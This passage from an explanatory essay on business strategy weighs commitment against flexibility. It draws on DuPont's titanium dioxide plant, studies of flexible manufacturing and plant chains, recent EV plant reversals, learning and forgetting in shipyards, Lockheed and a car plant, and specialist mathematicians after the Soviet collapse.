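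DuPont's share reached 43% in 1978, well short of its 51.8% target, partly because sulfate plants that it had expected to close stayed open. DuPont postponed De Lisle's second production line indefinitely, a flexibility it had kept by building in stages. By late 1977, though, it had spent $142 million on the first line and was prepared to finish it even if it might stand idle for a year.

DuPont's customers expected it to supply their future needs, which made it harder to cancel the plant. Its staff worried that cancelling would give the company "an image of having forestalled competitive expansions on a false premise." DuPont had in effect staked its reputation on the plant, much as Schelling's negotiators do when they announce their demands in public.

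### Why the larger firm may build first

Ghemawat also built a model to explain why the largest producer would be the one to add a plant. This example uses the revenue formulas from the slides. Customers want 8 units and will pay up to 1 for each. One firm has a capacity of 5 and another has 3, and there is room for one more plant, with a capacity of 1. Once total capacity exceeds 8, the firms undercut each other.

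| | Larger firm's average revenue | Smaller firm's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 5 | 3 |
| Larger firm builds | 5 | 2.5 |
| Smaller firm builds | 4 | 3.2 |

The new plant brings the larger firm no extra revenue. But if it costs only 0.1, the smaller firm will build it unless the larger firm builds it first. The larger firm would pay up to 1 to prevent this, while the smaller firm would pay at most 0.7 to own the plant rather than let its rival own it. The larger firm has more to lose from price cuts because it sells more.

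This result depends on one firm being able to build before the other. According to the slides, market shares converge in a similar model where both firms choose their capacity at the same time. The slides describe Ghemawat's version as a better fit for DuPont because the company announced De Lisle in advance.

In his book *Commitment*, Ghemawat argues more broadly that commitments explain why some firms keep outperforming others in the same industry. A competitor can copy a good idea, but it may not be worth copying a large plant in a market that has room for only one more. DuPont's rivals could in principle have developed their own low-grade process, but by one estimate the FTC cites, they would have taken about ten years to match DuPont's costs, and they would have needed large plants of their own to practice on.

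DuPont also showed a good deal of flexibility. It developed the chloride process after the Second World War partly to be able to use more kinds of ore. For years the process had no significant cost advantage, and in the 1960s DuPont built a plant for high-grade ore. It could commit so heavily to low-grade ore in 1972 because it had kept several processes going until then.

### Few chemical firms built idle capacity

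A single case like DuPont's can't show how often firms expand to keep others out. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) looked for the practice in 38 chemical product industries, using statistical models of investment and individual cases. He found that established firms rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry, and that they generally invested in much the same way as newcomers.

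This counts strongly against Spence's version of the theory but less so against Dixit's. In the earlier example, the established firm keeps the newcomer out by building 5 units instead of the 4.5 it would otherwise choose, and it uses all 5, so someone looking for idle plants would miss it. De Lisle would also be hard to classify, because the FTC found that DuPont had planned it to match forecast demand, not as a reserve. Still, if deterrence were common, established firms would presumably invest differently from newcomers, and Lieberman found that they generally didn't.

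His *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, also from 1987, examines how firms invested after newcomers entered 39 such industries. Where a few firms dominated, they invested faster after a newcomer entered, but cut back to make room when another established firm expanded. Reactions did not differ in this way in less concentrated industries. A commitment by an established firm may therefore make its rivals give way, as in the output example, while the same investment by a newcomer provokes the dominant firms to build more.

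### When both sides commit

The greatest danger of committing is that the rival commits at the same time. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where signing a letter binds the sender to its demand. If both sign before the other's letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible demands and can't make a deal, although both would have preferred one. Two firms can make the same mistake when they build plants. In the output example, a firm that expects its rival to wait will build a plant for 6 units. If both do this and demand is average, they produce 12 units and the price falls to zero.

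Firms that anticipate each other's commitments avoid this outcome but can still end up worse off. The table shows one firm's average earnings when the standard deviation of *a* is 3.

| | Rival waits | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 17 | 11.25 |
| Firm commits | 18 | 16 |

When both firms commit, each expects the other to do so and chooses 4 units. Committing is better for each firm whatever its rival does, but each earns 16 when both commit and would earn 17 if both waited. The break-even standard deviation of 4.24 applies only to a firm whose rival will wait. Against a rival that commits early, committing is better until the standard deviation reaches about 5.29. Between the two figures, each firm does best to copy the other, so both may commit only because each expects the other to.

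A race to build first can also make firms invest too early. In the theoretical model of *Real Options, Preemption, and the Dynamics of Industry Investments*, two firms try to pre-empt each other in a new market. The first investment comes earlier and is riskier than would be best for society. Investing early doesn't secure a lasting lead, because both firms are active once the market has grown enough.

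The firm that wins such a race may be the one that most overestimated demand. DuPont's staff expected demand to grow every year through the 1970s, but it hardly grew between 1972 and 1977. If a competitor had believed the same forecast and built a plant of similar size, neither plant would have been needed when it opened.

Announcing a plant early makes this less likely, since rivals can drop their own plans before they have spent much on them. DuPont announced De Lisle in 1974, before it had formally approved the spending. But an announcement made before the money is committed is easier to withdraw, so rivals have less reason to believe it.

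## How much does flexibility cost? Evidence from factories

In the retooling example, the specialized line earned 4 a year and the flexible line 2. The case for commitment depends heavily on such a gap. If a flexible factory cost no more to build and run than a specialized one, a firm would have little reason to specialize, except perhaps to convince rivals that it couldn't retreat. Stigler assumed in 1939 that a more adaptable plant has a higher minimum cost. Researchers who have studied factories since then disagree about how much higher, and some think the difference can be very small.

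### One task per factory

Wickham Skinner of Harvard Business School made the best-known case for specialized plants in *The Focused Factory* (1974). He argued that productivity suffers when a business puts too many products, markets and technologies into one facility, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How “Focused Factories” Deal With Disruption*.

One reason is that different customers need different things from the same plant. A customer who orders a million identical valves wants them cheap, so the plant should make them in long runs and keep its machines busy. Another needs six unusual valves by Friday, so the plant should keep a machine free. A plant that serves both has to compromise. Strategos, a consultancy, compares this to aircraft design. Engineers can build an aircraft that flies at Mach 3, carries 350 people or lands on a 500-foot runway, but not one that does all three. Skinner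 expected the focused factory to "out-produce, undersell, and quickly gain competitive edge over" a more complex one.

Variety also reduces production time. Suppose a machine runs for 40 hours a week and takes two hours to change from one product to another. If it makes five products, each once a week, it loses 10 hours, or a quarter of its output. If each change takes ten minutes, it loses only about 2%. The loss depends on how long each changeover takes, which a firm can work to shorten. Toyota cut the time for changing the dies on its large presses from hours to minutes in the decades after the Second World War.

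Skinner thought a company could specialize its production without giving up most of its products. It could divide a large building into "plants within a plant", each with its own workers, equipment and task.

For almost 25 years, researchers generally accepted Skinner's idea without much evidence. They disagreed about what focus meant. Some reduced it to making few products, although a plant with one product can still face very different demands from its customers.

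Skinner later co-wrote *The Strategy-focused Factory in Turbulent Times*, which argues that few unfocused factories outperform their competitors, but that a factory's key tasks change with its environment. Its example is a Hewlett-Packard server plant in Germany that changed its focus several times. A factory can therefore be narrow at any one time and still change over the years, so the question is how much each change costs.

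### The Model T

Ford's replacement of the Model T in 1927 is the most famous example of an expensive product change. Abernathy and Wayne centered *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974) on it, warning that pursuing ever lower costs can leave a company unable to change its product.

Ford was already using advanced machine tools for the Model N, an earlier car that sold 8,500 in 1906, according to Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*. For the Model T, it replaced general-purpose tools with machines that each did one operation on one part. The Henry Ford (2020), a museum in Michigan, exhibits the only surviving custom-designed tool from Ford's Highland Park plant, a milling machine.

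The car's price fell from about $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. Abernathy and Wayne found that, after inflation, it fell by about 15% with each doubling of cumulative production. O'Reilly's *Better, Simpler Strategy* gives a smaller fall in the cost of making each car, from $1,300 in 1909 to $840 in 1926, even though wages tripled. (Those figures can't be in the dollars of the day, since Ford would have been selling every car at a huge loss.)

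Some of this came from changes that were not specific to the Model T. WardsAuto credits the moving assembly line with a 90% gain in assembly productivity between 1913 and 1914. A moving line can carry a different car, but a machine that cuts only Model T engine blocks is nearly worthless once the engine changes.

Sources disagree on how long the 1927 changeover took. The Henry Ford's *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line* reports that workers and factories were idle for six months, while Ford says the shutdown lasted three. WardsAuto reports that the changeover cost $1 million a day. Ford's trouble continued into the next year, when it lost $72.2 million and built fewer cars than Chevrolet, according to Time magazine.

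These are large sums, but the Model T had been in production for 19 years. Six months at $1 million a day plus the 1928 loss comes to about $250 million. Ford had built some 15 million Model Ts, so the changeover cost roughly $17 per car, compared with a price cut of more than $500. Specialized machinery was worth that cost if it accounted for even a few percent of the price cut. Ford could also afford the loss because it had an accumulated surplus of $655 million at the end of 1927. A less wealthy company might have gone bankrupt.

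This calculation leaves out the customers Ford permanently lost to General Motors, which may have been the largest cost. But bad planning, rather than the specialized machines, caused some of the loss. Buyers had been moving to closed, more comfortable cars for years, and Henry Ford's staff had pleaded with him to replace the Model T. He then stopped making it before the company had finished developing a successor. If the new car had been ready, the same specialized plant would have been idle for less time.

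Chevrolet relied more than Ford on general-purpose machine tools, and it changed from a four-cylinder to a six-cylinder engine in about three weeks in late 1928, according to *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984), by the historian David Hounshell. This was a smaller change than Ford's, since Chevrolet didn't replace the whole car, but it suggests that by the late 1920s a carmaker could produce cheaply at very high volume without tying nearly every machine to one model.

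### Model changes at NUMMI

New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota, opened in 1984 in a plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors had closed. Toyota managed it. In *Flexibility Versus Efficiency*, Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1999) examined two major model changes there. They considered the plant far above the industry average in both efficiency and flexibility.

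Many organization theorists would not have expected this. They argued that efficiency requires bureaucracy, meaning fixed rules and procedures, and that bureaucracy gets in the way of change. NUMMI was highly bureaucratic, with detailed written instructions for each job. Adler and colleagues describe four mechanisms that helped it change anyway:

- Metaroutines are routines for changing other routines. If a plant has a standard procedure for redesigning a job, a team doesn't have to invent one each time the product changes.
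- Enrichment means that workers and suppliers contribute to nonroutine tasks, such as finding improvements, while they carry on with normal production.
- Switching means that the same people do routine work for a time and then move to nonroutine work, such as preparing for a new model.
- Partitioning means that some groups prepare the change while others keep producing.

The written instructions may have made change easier. With a record of exactly what each worker does and how long it takes, a team can work out on paper what will happen when a new dashboard adds eight seconds to one job, rather than finding out on the assembly line.

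NUMMI also changed models often enough to get good at it. If changeovers follow Wright's law with a learning rate of 20%, the fourth changeover costs about a third less than the first. Ford didn't have this practice in 1927, because it hadn't introduced an all-new car for 19 years. A plant that changes models more often may lower its retooling cost *R*, so its total cost would rise less than proportionally with the frequency of change *p*.

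But Adler and colleagues stress that the four mechanisms behind this flexibility depended on training, trust and leadership, which take years to build. General Motors owned half the plant and still struggled to reproduce its methods elsewhere. A company may therefore need to commit to one way of working for a long time before it can change products cheaply.

Workers also bore some of the burden of flexibility. In a separate 1997 article, Adler, Goldoftas and Levine studied NUMMI's 1993 model introduction, after which California's workplace safety agency cited the plant for paying too little attention to ergonomics. Measures of output and quality can miss this kind of burden.

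A single outstanding plant shows that efficiency and flexibility can go together, but not how often they do. Suarez, Cusumano and Fine studied sixteen plants that assemble printed circuit boards, using visits, questionnaires and interviews. Their paper in MIT Sloan Management Review, *An Empirical Study of Flexibility in Manufacturing*, reports that the plants that handled more products, or introduced new ones more easily, did not generally have higher costs or lower quality.

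That result is weaker than it looks. A well-run plant is likely to have low costs and cope well with variety, and managers will give more products to the plants that can handle them. So even if variety raised costs in every plant, the most flexible plants might not have the highest costs. To measure the cost of flexibility, one would have to track how the same plant's costs changed as it took on more products.

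### Ten plants and ten extra links

NUMMI's flexibility mostly meant switching from one model to the next. A plant can also make several products during the same period and vary the mix as orders come in. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, asked how many products each plant needs to be able to make. Jordan worked for General Motors, where managers had to decide on tooling and capacity one to three years before production. Sales forecasts made that early had been off by about 40% on average.

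They start with two plants, each able to make 100 units, and two products. Demand for each product is 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the firm sets production after seeing demand. If each plant makes only one product, expected sales are 167 units. If each can make both, expected sales are 178, because the plants can fully meet demand when it is 50 for one product and 150 for the other. To get about the same sales from dedicated plants, the firm would have to add 15 units of capacity to each.

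Flexibility between two plants is simple, but the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with more plants and products. Jordan and Graves therefore simulated ten plants, each with a capacity of 100, and ten products, each with an expected demand of 100. Demand for each product could range from 20 to 180, with a standard deviation of about 40. They use the word "link" for a product paired with a plant that can make it.

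| Arrangement | Links | Expected sales | Capacity used | Share of the gain from full flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product per plant | 10 | 853 | 85.3% | 0% |
| Five separate pairs of plants | 20 | 896 | 89.6% | 43% |
| One chain with a link missing | 19 | 929 | 92.9% | 75% |
| One closed chain | 20 | 950 | 95.0% | 96% |
| Every product in every plant | 100 | 954 | 95.4% | 100% |

In the closed chain, each plant makes its own product and its neighbor's. Plant 1 starts with product A, plant 2 with B, and so on. Jordan and Graves then add A to plant 2, B to plant 3, and so on around the circle, ending with J at plant 1.

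Suppose customers want 130 of A, 70 of D and 100 of each other product. Plant 1 makes 100 of A, and plant 2 makes the other 30, which leaves it room for only 70 of B. Plant 3 makes the remaining 30 of B and 70 of C. Plant 4 makes the remaining 30 of C and all 70 of D. Plant 4's spare capacity has in effect moved to product A, although plant 4 can't make A.

With five separate pairs, plants 1 and 2 share products A and B, and plants 3 and 4 share C and D. Each plant still makes two products, but the first pair is now 30 units short and the second has 30 units of idle capacity. The number of products each plant can make is therefore a poor measure of a company's flexibility.

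Full flexibility adds so little because the chain rarely misses demand that full flexibility could meet. Any one product can draw on two plants, or 200 units, which is more than its demand ever reaches. Two neighboring products can draw on three plants between them, so they run short only if their combined demand is above 300, which is 50% more than expected. If total demand is above 1,000, even full flexibility can't meet all of it.

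The final link adds 21 units to expected sales, more than twice the average gain from the nine links before it. Without it, product J has no second plant, and plant 1 has nothing else to make when A sells badly. The 80 links beyond the closed chain add only 4 units combined.

Jordan and Graves found the same pattern in a more realistic model of 16 General Motors vehicles and eight assembly plants, using data they had altered to protect company secrets. Most of the plants already made more than one vehicle. Full flexibility would have required 110 additional links and raised expected sales from 1.76 million to 1.92 million vehicles. Six well-chosen links achieved 94% of that gain, with no plant making more than four vehicles. Several different sets of six did about equally well, so managers could choose a cheap one.

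The links can also connect similar products. One plant could make a truck and a van, and another could make the van and a car, so trucks and cars would share capacity without any plant making both. That answers part of Skinner's objection, since each factory could keep a fairly narrow task.

### What the links are worth

Jordan and Graves measured sales but not costs, so their results cover only the benefits of flexibility. But a firm can use their figures for the ten plants to work out how much it could afford to pay for flexibility. If each car sells for $3,000 more than it costs to make in a dedicated plant, the closed chain is worth having when it adds less than about $306 to the cost of each car, because 950 × ($3,000 − $306) is roughly 853 × $3,000. Going from the chain to full flexibility is worth at most about another $13 per car, even if the chain adds no cost.

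A chain could cost more than $306 per car if practice lowers costs a great deal. Suppose two plants each build half the cars of a given model. Each has half the experience with the model that a single plant building all of them would have. At a learning rate of 20%, the work that improves with practice would cost 25% more. If this work costs $1,500 per car in a single plant, splitting the model adds $375 per car, and the firm should stay with dedicated plants. Each plant could reduce the added cost by making its neighbor's model only when necessary, but it would then have little practice with that model when it had to make it.

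The benefits also shrink when demands for different products rise and fall together. When total capacity equals expected demand, Jordan and Graves give an approximate formula for total expected sales:

*mμ* − 0.4*σ*√[*m*²*ρ* + *Km*(1 − *ρ*)].

Here *m* is the number of products, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of demand for each product, *ρ* is the correlation between demands for any two products, and *K* is the number of separate chains. The second term is the lost sales. If demands are independent (*ρ* = 0), dividing the number of chains by four halves the lost sales.

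With ten products, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the formula gives the following expected sales.

| Correlation between products | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dedicated plants | 880 | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| One chain | 962 | 927 | 904 | 880 |

If all ten products sell badly at once, no plant has a better product to switch to. A chain of plants that make only sports cars would not help a company much if buyers lost interest in sports cars.

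The suppliers need to be flexible too. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on supply chains, which draws on work by Graves and Tomlin, gives an example with two stages of production and two equally likely patterns of demand. Under one pattern the first stage falls 50 units short, and under the other the second stage does. Each stage has an expected shortfall of 25 units, but the supply chain as a whole falls 50 short every time, so a manager who looked at only one stage would underestimate the shortfall by half.

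The 96% figure also depends on the number of plants. In later mathematical work on very large networks with balanced supply and demand, a chain of two products per plant was guaranteed only about 70% of the benefit of full flexibility when demand followed a normal distribution, and 58% when it followed a uniform one. Both are still large gains from adding one product per plant.

### Electric-vehicle plants

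Carmakers recently faced this choice on a large scale. An electric car has a heavy battery and no engine, fuel tank or exhaust, so a plant that builds only electric cars can have a simpler layout. A plant that builds electric and gasoline cars on one line needs space and workers for both, but it can change how many of each it builds.

General Motors and Ford both planned US factories that would build only electric trucks. Demand grew more slowly than they had expected, and a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers ended in September 2025. In June 2025 General Motors said its Orion plant in Michigan, which it had been preparing for electric trucks, would build gasoline pickups and large SUVs from early 2027. It took a $1.6 billion charge in October 2025 for its reduced electric-vehicle plans and announced another $6 billion in January 2026. In December 2025 Ford announced charges of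 about $19.5 billion and said its new plant in Tennessee would build gasoline trucks instead of electric ones, starting in 2029.

These sums overstate the cost of dedicated assembly plants because they also include cancelled models, battery ventures and payments to suppliers. Of the $6 billion that General Motors announced in January, about $4.2 billion was for supplier settlements and similar cash costs. A mixed assembly line wouldn't have avoided most of these costs, because the company had also committed to batteries and parts that only electric vehicles use.

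Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, designed its main vehicle platforms to take gasoline, hybrid or electric drive, so it was more flexible than a company with only dedicated designs. In February 2026 it still announced charges of about €22 billion, much of them for scaling back its electric plans. Its flexible platforms evidently did not protect it from the cost of overestimating demand.

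General Motors also had a mixed plant in Spring Hill, Tennessee, where it built the electric Cadillac Lyriq alongside gasoline SUVs. In 2025, it decided to add a gasoline Chevrolet there. Spring Hill could build more gasoline vehicles without first ending electric-vehicle production, whereas Orion would be out of production for years while GM converted it.

Dedication has worked for some firms. Tesla has only ever made electric cars, and it reported that its average cost per vehicle fell below $35,000 at the end of 2024, the lowest in its history. The Chinese carmaker BYD stopped making cars that run only on gasoline in 2022 and earned about 40 billion yuan in 2024. But BYD is only a partial example, since more than half the cars it sold that year were plug-in hybrids, which also have a gasoline engine. It had committed to batteries, which plug-in hybrids and all-electric cars both use, without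 assuming which type would sell better.

For years BMW built gasoline, hybrid and electric cars on the same lines, including at its main plant in Munich. It plans to make only electric cars in Munich from the end of 2027, and its new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, makes only electric cars. Other BMW plants will keep building several types. A mixed line is most useful while nobody knows how many electric cars will sell. Once a company is more confident of the volume, it can dedicate a plant to electric cars.

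None of this evidence measures the cost of a mixed line. A company that abandons a dedicated plant reports the loss as one large charge, but if a mixed line adds $200 to the cost of every car, the company pays that every year without having to announce it. Comparing write-downs therefore favors flexibility. Comparing Tesla's costs with those of older carmakers favors specialization, because Tesla also had larger volumes, more experience with electric cars and different models. Tesla and BYD also sold heavily in China, where demand for electric cars grew much faster than in the United States.

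### Which capacity to make flexible

Jordan and Graves point out that flexibility has no value if a firm builds only as much capacity as it is certain to use. In their two-plant example, each product always sells at least 50 units. If a firm built a dedicated 50-unit plant for each product and a shared flexible plant of 100 units, half its capacity would be specialized, but expected sales would still be 178 units, the same as if all 200 units of capacity were flexible.

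But three plants might cost more than two. If the 0.6 rule for plant costs applied, they would cost 16% more to build than two plants of 100 units each, so the firm would need to save at least that much by specializing. It might do better to put a dedicated line and a flexible line in the same building, much like Skinner's plants within a plant.

Where links between plants are cheap, a company rarely has to choose between a fully specialized factory and a fully flexible one. It does have to decide how much volume it can count on, which products are unlikely to lose demand at the same time, and whether its suppliers can adjust to a change in the product mix. General Motors and Ford misjudged the volume they could count on. They dedicated plants to electric trucks based on the sales they expected, when it would have been safer to dedicate only enough capacity for sales in a bad year.

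## Does experience keep its value after a change?

A company that retools a factory can list the machines it has to scrap, but it can't easily tell how much of its experience it is losing. The earlier calculation of how long a specialized process takes to pay off assumed that experience lasts in full until the market changes, and that the producer then starts again from almost nothing. Neither assumption fits real producers very well. Some have lost experience while still making the same product, and others have kept most of it when the product changed.

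The same question matters to anyone who spends ten years mastering one subject. The evidence seems contradictory, because faster change made deep knowledge more valuable among mathematicians but seems to make experience less valuable in technical jobs.

### Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 nearly identical cargo ships called Liberty ships. The labor needed for each ship fell quickly, and economists came to treat the yards as a classic case of learning-by-doing, though some of the fall had other causes. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records from the National Archives to add data that earlier researchers had lacked on the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of the ships. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the equipment figures, and the yards achieved part of the productivity gain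 by sacrificing quality.

This greatly affects the case for commitment. If labor per ship falls by 20% with each doubling of output, but new cranes account for half of the fall, the true learning rate is about 11%. In the earlier example, a producer with one process recovered its early losses in about six years at a learning rate of 20%, but needed 36 years at 10%.

The three sources of the gain also differ in whether they help after a change. A yard can use a crane on a different ship, but a welder's practice may or may not help with a new hull. A yard that saves hours by working less carefully gains nothing it can use on the next ship.

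Researchers have also disagreed about whether the yards' experience lost value over time. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) reported that it did, so that a ship built last month did more for current productivity than one built a year ago. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson returned to the archives and allowed for differences in what the yards were building. He found a much smaller loss than earlier researchers had, and possibly none.

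### An airliner that became harder to build

The best evidence of forgetting comes from Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars on them. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the company's records of the labor that went into each plane. Military producers usually build to a steady schedule, but Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year, which makes it much easier to see what happens to experience when production slows.

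At first, labor per plane fell much as Wright's law predicts. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Labor per plane then rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

Lockheed's labor per plane peaked after output had recovered, more than two years after a strike in late 1977. The strike therefore doesn't explain the peak. Nor was Lockheed simply keeping idle workers on the payroll, since labor per plane would then have been highest when output was lowest.

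Benkard therefore let experience fade:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month.

With δ = 1, no experience is lost, and the formula reduces to cumulative output, as in Wright's law. He estimated δ at 0.96, which means that Lockheed ended a year with 61% of the experience it had at the start. Allowing for forgetting removed more than three-quarters of the error left by Wright's law.

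Because of forgetting, a factory producing at a steady rate stops gaining experience once each month's losses equal that month's output. With δ = 0.96, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, which is about 42 planes for a factory that builds 20 a year and 83 for one that builds 40. On Benkard's estimates, once both factories reached those limits, the faster one would need about 35% less labor per plane, and more time in business would not close the gap. A factory that stopped for a year would need 36% more labor for its next plane than for the last one it built before stopping.

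A firm that commits to one product may have to keep producing it at a high rate just to keep its advantage. If a slump cuts production, the firm loses sales and then makes the product less efficiently afterward.

Part of the reason may be a union contract that required Lockheed to fill job openings from within if possible, including the openings this created. A single opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. Layoffs also moved people between jobs, because senior workers displaced junior ones. Benkard has no data on individual employees, so he can't say how much of the loss came from people changing jobs and how much from people forgetting.

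In the late 1970s Lockheed also introduced a new version, the L-1011-500, with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard estimates that about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other. The first -500 therefore took about 25% more labor than an ordinary L-1011 would have at the time. By the same formula, losing the other 30% set Lockheed back about as much as nearly nine months without production.

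Benkard also estimated what different production schedules would have cost.

| Schedule | Average labor per plane (hours) |
|---|---|
| What Lockheed did | 381,500 |
| Same versions, steady 20 a year | 385,100 |
| One version, steady 20 a year | 373,700 |
| One version, steady 40 a year | 324,600 |

Building only one version would have saved about 3%, and doubling the rate of production would have saved another 13%. Variety was therefore a much smaller problem for Lockheed than low volume. If the -500 brought in orders that kept the factory busier, it could have increased the company's total experience.

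The 70% figure is less certain than the rate of forgetting. It rises to as much as 79% when Benkard includes the prices of materials or oil, and it becomes much less precise when he includes a separate penalty for building two versions at once. It comes from two versions of one plane, built in the same factories, and Benkard treats it as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

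Fear of losing experience can also keep a firm from improving. Industry executives told Benkard that even changes meant to raise efficiency could lower it, because they upset workers' routines. Aircraft makers therefore kept their processes the same for as long as they could. This makes sense if a change would bring only a small gain, but it could lead a company to reject a better process for years.

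### Where a car plant kept its knowledge

Because workers at Lockheed might spend four weeks on one assembly, much of the company's experience was probably in their memory and manual skill. A car plant repeats its tasks thousands of times a week and has more opportunity to build what it learns into its tools and procedures. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a plant that had just redesigned its car, rearranged its assembly line and moved to working in teams. Their records covered several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars over one year of production.

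The researchers measured defects instead of costs, because the speed of the line depended partly on demand and holidays. In mid-August, the plant recorded about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later it recorded about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. Each doubling of cumulative output reduced defects by about 19%.

The plant's equipment hardly changed during the year, so new machines can't explain the improvement as they partly did in the shipyards. Defects did not fall over time once Levitt and colleagues allowed for output, so the passage of time can't explain it either. Separate inspections of finished cars showed a similar fall in defects, which suggests that workers had not simply become less careful about reporting problems.

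Then the plant changed its workers and its products at different times, which makes it possible to compare the two.

Seven weeks after production began, the car plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first. From the start, the new workers made slightly fewer defects than the experienced workers, although they might have been expected to start at 70 per car. Over the year, their defect rate averaged 5% to 10% lower than the first shift's. The first shift had about 15% more defects while the second was starting up, possibly because managers and engineers were busy elsewhere.

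New versions of the car were much more disruptive. By the time the plant introduced a second version in December, it had reduced defects on the original by 85%. The second version started with fewer defects than the original had started with, but far more than the original had by then. It took four weeks to catch up. A third version never caught up that year. In the last 12 weeks it averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with 8 for each of the others.

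The third version was a specialized form of the original. Introducing it raised defects on the original by almost 30% but had no clear effect on the second version. Similar products can therefore interfere with each other, perhaps because they compete for the same engineers' attention. The calculations for chains of factories left out this effect. A chain that links similar cars saves on equipment, but each new model might temporarily raise defects on a similar model in the chain.

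Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the plant's knowledge was in its equipment or organization. If it had been mainly in the workers, a new shift would have had to learn it again. Someone might have adjusted a tool, rearranged a workstation or written a better instruction, and the night shift benefited as much as the day shift. The same stations tended to have problems on both shifts. Absences also made little difference. Keeping them at the level of one of the plant's better weeks or days would have lowered average defects by only about 1%.

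The evidence on absences is weaker than the evidence on the second shift, because team members rotated through each other's jobs, so a colleague who knew the work could fill in for anyone absent. The researchers also can't rule out that a week of watching was enough to pass on most of what the first shift knew, although that wouldn't explain why the second shift did better.

They also estimated that the plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience each week, much faster than at Lockheed. This estimate deserves little weight because production never stopped for long and allowing for forgetting barely improved the model's fit.

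The factory studies suggest that whether experience keeps its value after a change depends on where a firm keeps it. Knowledge in tools and instructions survives when people leave, but a tool adjusted for one car may be wrong for another. Workers take their knowledge with them when they leave, though a skilled worker can often adapt it to a new product. A firm that expects high turnover should write things down and improve its equipment, while one that expects its products to change should probably spend more on keeping its employees, although none of these studies tests that advice directly.

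### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

A person can't store experience in a workstation, so they have to choose between knowing one subject well and knowing several less well. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili found that mathematicians in fast-changing fields did better by specializing, though many people would advise them to learn several subjects.

This is usually hard to study because researchers cause the change in their own field. If specialists do well in a fast-moving field, they may be the reason it is moving fast. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a way around this problem. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subjects, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, but the government kept them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. After 1989, decades of their results became available almost at once.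 Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet colleagues had already done a lot of work on such problems.

Teodoridis and colleagues followed about 6,300 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. Each had published at least four papers before the Soviet Union collapsed. The researchers excluded papers with a Soviet co-author so that the results would not reflect direct help from Soviet mathematicians.

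To tell specialists from generalists, they used the share of each person's papers from the 1980s that fell into each of 33 branches of theoretical mathematics:

diversification = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares).

A mathematician who published in only one branch scores 0 and counts as a specialist. Generalists had to score above 0.290, and Teodoridis and colleagues excluded people who fell between the two groups. Someone with five papers in each of two branches scores 0.293 and just qualifies as a generalist, while someone with six in one and four in the other scores 0.279 and does not. A "generalist" here can be a theoretical mathematician who works in two branches, which is far more specialized than most people would expect.

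They also ranked the branches by how much Soviet mathematicians had contributed to them. To measure a person's exposure, they divided 1 by the rank of each paper's branch and averaged the results. Someone who wrote only about integral equations, the top-ranked branch, scored 1, and someone who wrote only about Fourier analysis, the second-ranked, scored 0.5. They treated the top 10% on this measure as working in fast-moving fields and everyone else as working in slower ones.

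The method compares how much the gap between specialists and generalists changed after 1989 in the fast fields with how much it changed in the slower ones. Anything that helped all specialists equally, such as a new fashion among hiring committees, cancels out.

The table shows results for citation-weighted papers, counting each paper as one plus the number of later papers that cited it by 2014. The second column of figures covers a matched sample of 2,038 specialists and 2,038 generalists with similar publication records before the collapse. The figures comparing specialists with generalists in fast fields, and those for specialists in the matched sample, combine the published estimates.

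| Change after 1989 | All mathematicians | Matched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slower fields | −22% | −21% |
| Specialists relative to generalists, fast fields | +42% | +71% |
| Generalists in fast fields relative to those in slower fields | −37% | −46% |
| Specialists in fast fields relative to those in slower fields | +16% | +18% |

After the collapse, specialists in fast fields gained 42% on generalists counting papers and their citations, or 27% counting papers alone. The best-known figure from the research, 83%, also includes citations, and it measures how much more the gap moved in specialists' favor in fast fields than in slower ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow* therefore overstates the result in reporting that specialists published 83% more papers than generalists after the collapse, relative to the previous decade.

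Most of the 83% comes from generalists doing worse. Compared with their counterparts in slower fields, specialists in fast fields did 16% better and generalists did 37% worse. The specialists' work got more attention, but they published only about 5% more papers than specialists in slower fields, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Several checks support the basic finding. The gaps between the groups were not already moving in this direction before 1989. The pattern was similar for the most cited 5% of papers from each year. It also appeared in Japan, which received hardly any Soviet mathematicians, so competition with Soviet immigrants for jobs can't be the main explanation.

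### Why depth paid when the field sped up

Teodoridis and colleagues explain the result by treating new ideas as combinations of existing ones. A generalist can combine ideas from different fields, and a specialist can combine the newest results in a field with older ones. The pace of change affects which kind of combination is more plentiful.

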